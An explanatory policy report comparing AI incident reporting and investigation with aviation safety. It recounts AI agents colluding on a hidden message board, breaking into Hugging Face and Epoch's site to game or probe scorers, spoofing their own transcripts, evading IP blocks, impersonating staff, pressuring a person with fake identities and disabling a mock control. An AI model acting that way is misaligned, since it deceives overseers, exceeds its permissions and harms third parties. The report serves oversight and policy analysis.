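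The agreement limits what recipients can do with the information. For example, Google could use a warning from Anthropic to improve a safety test or strengthen its defences, but not to make its own model more attractive to customers. This makes sharing with rivals less risky, although a company might find it hard to prove that a competitor had broken the rule.

An agent's misconduct does not fit neatly into the three categories. If an agent breaks into another business, its developer could report the hacking skill as a capability of concern, or the hole in the test environment as a weakness. But the agreement's published description does not say that members must explain what their agents did, why staff missed it, or what the company changed afterwards. Pilots who report to NASA usually give this kind of account.

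The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large the improvements were. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described the agreement's use as unclear and found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared incident data with other companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public description of a security flaw could help attackers, but the Forum could still publish how many warnings its members exchanged and how many led to changes.

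The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. That prediction is realistic, but if shared information were completely exempt, a company could send embarrassing information to its competitors and never tell the government. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the event, so that sharing would neither create the duty nor remove it.

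Antitrust law in the United States limits cooperation between rivals by banning agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Telling a rival how criminals bypassed a model's safeguards carries little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement by two developers to delay their new models until both had fixed the same flaw would be riskier, because customers would have to wait longer for either model.

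In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share threat information, according to Mills. The exemption might reassure the companies' lawyers about sharing warnings of outside attacks, but it is less clear whether a developer's report of its own agent's misconduct would count as threat information.

### A standards body without a regulator

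OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of November, it still appeared to be only a plan.

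SAFA would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also support outside testing before a model's release and approve auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* adds that the rules might include common criteria for deciding which incidents are serious and what information companies must share.

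Common rules could make honest reporting less damaging to a company. If only one developer publishes its incidents, customers may conclude that its models are the most dangerous. If all of them publish, no company stands out just for reporting. Suppose this halves D from 100 to 50 in the example. By staying silent, the company now avoids an expected cost of 35 but faces an expected penalty of 15. It would still stay silent, but relief of just over 20 would change its decision, compared with just over 55 before.

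This advantage depends on who joins. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to take part in SAFA's first round of assessments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA's members would therefore publish their failures while some competitors did not.

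The companies' model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it. Under the plan The Information described, SAFA would have no regulator backing it, unlike FINRA and INPO, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

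The White House first considered a joint public and private body and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules, according to 李. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

A separate international pledge has a similar weakness. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" and promised to give early warning of problems. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

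### The advantage of having so few companies

The small number of developers makes anonymity difficult but also less necessary. The FAA needs pilots to volunteer their mistakes because it cannot put an inspector in every cockpit, but a government could put inspectors at every frontier developer. The NRC typically stations two at each nuclear plant. Doing the same at six AI companies would take only 12 inspectors, plus specialists to support them.

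The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar argument about testing models before release. It estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers and suggests that relying on government assessments could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors, and more independent. It also warns that a government testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out. The same would be true of inspections. NIST's AI centre, with a budget of $10 million a year, would struggle to hire and keep people whom AI companies could pay far more.

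In the original example, inspectors who raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 70% would lead the company to report, even without a safe harbour or a larger penalty. Silence would avoid an expected cost of 30, while the expected penalty for concealment would be 35. Inspectors could have this effect without finding every incident themselves, as long as they made the company doubt that an incident could stay hidden.

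Inspectors would need access to the evidence. An inspector with an office in the building but no right to read AI agents' logs might learn little more than a journalist. Even with full access, inspectors can miss things, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. They may also become too friendly with the people they see every day, so the government would need to rotate them and have others check their work.

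The number of developers may also grow. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, many more companies will soon be able to run agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors could still watch the few companies at the frontier, but not every business that uses an older model.

Compulsory oversight is also better at establishing what happened than why. Logs can show that an agent left its test environment at 2 a.m., but not that an engineer had worried about the environment for weeks and said nothing because the test was already late. She is more likely to admit this to someone who cannot punish her or tell her employer.

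## Who investigates after a report, and does anyone act on it?

After a US plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates with legal powers and publishes its conclusions, but it cannot force the aviation regulator to act on them. Frontier AI has no such investigator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company investigated the breach itself and invited outside researchers to study part of it. When one developer fixes a test environment, others can copy the fix fairly easily, but fixes to a model's behaviour are much harder to copy or check.

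### Aviation's compulsory side

A federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 830, requires airlines and other operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, or a pilot becoming too ill to do her job. The operator must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the NTSB takes charge of them, and file a written report within 10 days of an accident.

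The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated it from the department in 1975, reasoning that investigators could not properly judge agencies they belonged to. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. When the NTSB sends the FAA a recommendation, the Department of Transportation has 90 days to say whether it will comply and, if not, why.

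The NTSB depends on the companies it investigates, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Under its party system, the manufacturer, the airline and often the unions help gather facts, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers. In a study commissioned by the NTSB, the RAND Corporation warned in 2000 that parties facing large lawsuits might still try to steer an investigation.

Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions, including its view of the cause, out of lawsuits for damages. A victim's family can still use the facts that investigators collected, such as recorder data. An engineer who helps the investigators therefore has less reason to fear that her employer will lose a lawsuit because of their conclusions.

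Flight recorders supply much of the evidence. The data recorder on a modern airliner stores at least 88 kinds of measurement from the last 25 hours, but many cockpit voice recorders keep only two hours of sound. When a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the event. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, and Congress required them four months after the Alaska flight.

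### Warnings that did not prevent the next crash

On 28 October 2018, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Bali to Jakarta, because a faulty sensor made the nose seem too high. The crew switched off the motor that adjusts the tail and landed safely. In the aircraft's log, the captain listed some of the warnings he had seen, but he left out the continuous stall warning and the fact that switching off the motor had solved the problem.

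Mechanics did not find the fault, and a different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's final report listed the missing details in the log among the contributing factors.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give 737 MAX pilots instructions for this kind of fault, but the instructions did not name MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, roughly one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people.

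Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, named MCAS as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the report did not adequately address the crew's actions.

More reporting would probably not have prevented the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, because within five weeks of the first, the FAA had already estimated that the danger was serious. It relied on pilots to handle the fault until a fix was ready. Waiting for a complete investigation would not have helped either, because Indonesia published its final report on the first crash seven months after the second.

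The FAA had even more warning before 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter hit a regional jet approaching Washington National airport, killing all 67 people in the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along a published route beneath the path to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that kept to the route's 200-foot altitude limit could pass about 75 feet below a landing jet.

Six weeks later, the NTSB published an analysis of existing data on 944,179 airline flights at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The agency found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the 15,214 encounters probably broke no rule, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other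 aircraft by eye. But pilots had received automatic collision warnings about helicopters near the airport at least once a month since 2011.

In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on earlier recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. The FAA could have counted the close approaches years earlier, but it closed the dangerous part of the route only after the crash.

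### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach?

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the breach. Hugging Face pieced together about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and from records the agents had left on an outside server, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified unauthorised communication between agents, the agents' persistence and weaknesses in its infrastructure as contributing factors.

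On 29 July OpenAI also agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' hidden message board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

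Their findings changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found a stranger sequence of events:

1. The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.
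2. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in.
3. But their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.
4. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

OpenAI had not actually set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. They could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

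The transcripts also showed how the agents worked together. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

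### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would be effective.

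The investigators could not run new tests on the unreleased model that was most involved in the attack. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They warned that this analysis was often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and, to protect its intellectual property, limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

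| | NTSB investigation | METR and Redwood Research investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | The NTSB can demand it | Whatever OpenAI chose to provide |
| Company's control over the report | It can propose findings but not remove any | It could remove non-public information |
| Use in lawsuits | Courts cannot admit the conclusions in damages suits | No special protection |
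| Response to recommendations | The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days | No duty to reply |
| Time from event to final report | Often a year or more | About six weeks |

OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators access. When they found gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data. The investigation also finished far sooner than one by the NTSB would have, which matters when a developer may be training its next model within weeks.

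But some of the most important questions fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who uncovered the probing, argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing at the time. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described.

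*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced similar activity back to at least 6 March. It could link only some of that activity to OpenAI because it relied on public traces on a web security service. OpenAI could have checked the rest against its own records.

A company that investigates itself may also miss incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first review of its cybersecurity tests had missed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026).

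GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. ExecutiveGov reports that US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have a basis in law, unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it would not be a regulator, like the NTSB, so someone else would have to act on its findings.

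### Two accounts of the same test

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave about 40 agents an impossible task to see how they would respond. It asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this.

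On 20 October the agents started searching Epoch's real website for passwords and test records. Epoch noticed and set up a "hotline" where the agents could write to its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, they sent 487 messages in three hours, some posing as Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted on its site. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

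The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found the real site's IP address. When Trajectory Labs blocked that address, an agent found another. Trajectory Labs then blocked direct connections, but an agent retrieved the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October in which the agents would have internet access, and the agents attacked its real site again.

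Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs both published accounts in November. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported that the agents had reached no private data. Readers need both accounts to follow the whole episode, because Epoch could describe what arrived at its website, but Trajectory Labs had the agents' instructions and transcripts, which showed what had led up to it.

Trajectory Labs admitted that it had started without Epoch's consent or enough safeguards, Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reported. It also described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. It suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch proposed that testers should get consent before a test, monitor it closely, and report fully afterwards.

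No law required either account. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, because a second witness makes it harder to leave out embarrassing facts. But many incidents stay within one company's systems and have no second witness. No independent party checked the two accounts, and Google would have been better placed than either organisation to study how the model's training had contributed.

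### A flight recorder for agents

SAFE's supporters have compared the software that runs and monitors an agent to a flight recorder. A good record would contain the agent's instructions, the exact version of the model, its permissions, every command it ran, every result it received and any reasoning it wrote out. In some ways this is better evidence than a flight recorder provides, because Wijk and colleagues could read what agents wrote before joining the attack, whereas crash investigators know only what the pilots said aloud.

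But an agent may be able to alter its own record. The agents in the Hugging Face attack developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small tests, and the steps to set up the trick were still visible, but they could not rule out that they had missed better-hidden cases.

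Developers can reduce this problem by recording commands on a separate system that the agent cannot access. Those records would show what the agent did but not necessarily why, since a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever most influenced its answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to match the hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention hints more or less often.

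The agents that attacked Hugging Face often discussed cheating and fake transcripts plainly in their reasoning and showed little interest in hiding it. An investigator can therefore treat a written plan to cheat as strong evidence of intent to cheat, especially if the agent then carries it out. But if the reasoning does not mention cheating, that is only weak evidence that the agent was not trying to cheat.

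Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an AI incident. Engineers can feed the same false sensor reading into the original 737 MAX software and expect the same response. An AI model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead an agent to take different actions later. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent also responded to messages from hundreds of others. NIST's workshop report lists this among the main obstacles to investigating AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

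UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reviewed 122 test runs from 2026 and found that agents had gone beyond their permitted actions in 10 of them. Suppose a particular kind of misbehaviour occurs at that rate, about 8% of runs, and each run is independent. If investigators repeat the test ten times, the chance that they see nothing is:

(112/122)^10 ≈ 0.43

They would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000.

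After an AI incident, cloud companies, resellers and model developers may each have part of the evidence, so participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to guarantee access to it. They also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them, MeriTalk reported. Aviation has faced a similar conflict over cockpit voice recordings. The NTSB may not release them to the public, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. NIST plans to study what AI logs should contain but has set no deadline for new guidance.

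### Which lessons transfer?

The aviation industry learns from single crashes partly because aircraft of the same type share a design. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS on one 737 MAX could do the same on any other, so regulators grounded them all. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if one tends to attack other companies when it gets stuck, the rest probably do too, as the behaviour of hundreds of OpenAI's agents suggests. A developer can also replace every copy it hosts within hours, whereas US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

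The comparison is weaker between companies. OpenAI cannot install Anthropic's corrected model the way two airlines can install the same corrected part. Models also change much faster than aircraft. Gemini 4 Argon had been out only a week when it began probing Epoch's website, according to Geekweek. If an investigation into a model took as long as the NTSB's inquiry into the Washington collision, the developer might have replaced the model before the report came out.

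Containment fixes are the easiest for other developers to adopt, because they concern ordinary software and do not depend on which model is running. The agents first reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply software packages. Its maker, JFrog, released a corrected version that any company using the program could install. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI also promised to restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better, monitor agents' reasoning more closely and respond to incidents faster. Other developers could take the same steps without seeing OpenAI's models.

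Other organisations still have to apply the lesson. By late August, anyone could read that OpenAI's agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. In October, Trajectory Labs' agents did much the same with their own shared package store. Unlike United's warning in 1974, this one was public, but nobody was responsible for making sure every testing company acted on it.

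Lessons about test design also transfer well. The agents in OpenAI's test, the agents in Trajectory Labs' test, and the model in Anthropic's fourth break-in all had tasks they could not complete. Anthropic's model had made its task unsolvable by giving its target the wrong address, and it had no way to quit. These incidents involved models from three developers, which suggests that the danger is shared. Testers can check that tasks are possible and give agents a way to report that they are stuck. If they deliberately set an impossible task, as Trajectory Labs did, they can run it without an internet connection.

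Fixing a model's behaviour is harder. After a model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic also described its newer models as less likely to take destructive actions than Mythos 5, which had used fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software. Mythos 5 had been very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after staff told it that it was dealing with real people. Both of Anthropic's statements are about likelihood because a developer cannot directly remove a bad habit from a model.

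Testing can show that misbehaviour has become rarer but not that it has gone. Suppose a retrained model behaves well in 1,000 test runs in a row. A model that misbehaved in 3 of every 1,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of doing this:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. If its customers ran a million agent sessions a day, there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day.

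Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one study, OpenAI found that, contrary to what many people would expect, models respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests if they often reasoned about what a test was checking for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they could not give an exact failure rate.

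Containment can protect people even when a behaviour fix fails. In its final experiments, Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no network and added a mock control that appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled the mock control in all three complete runs but still had no network access.
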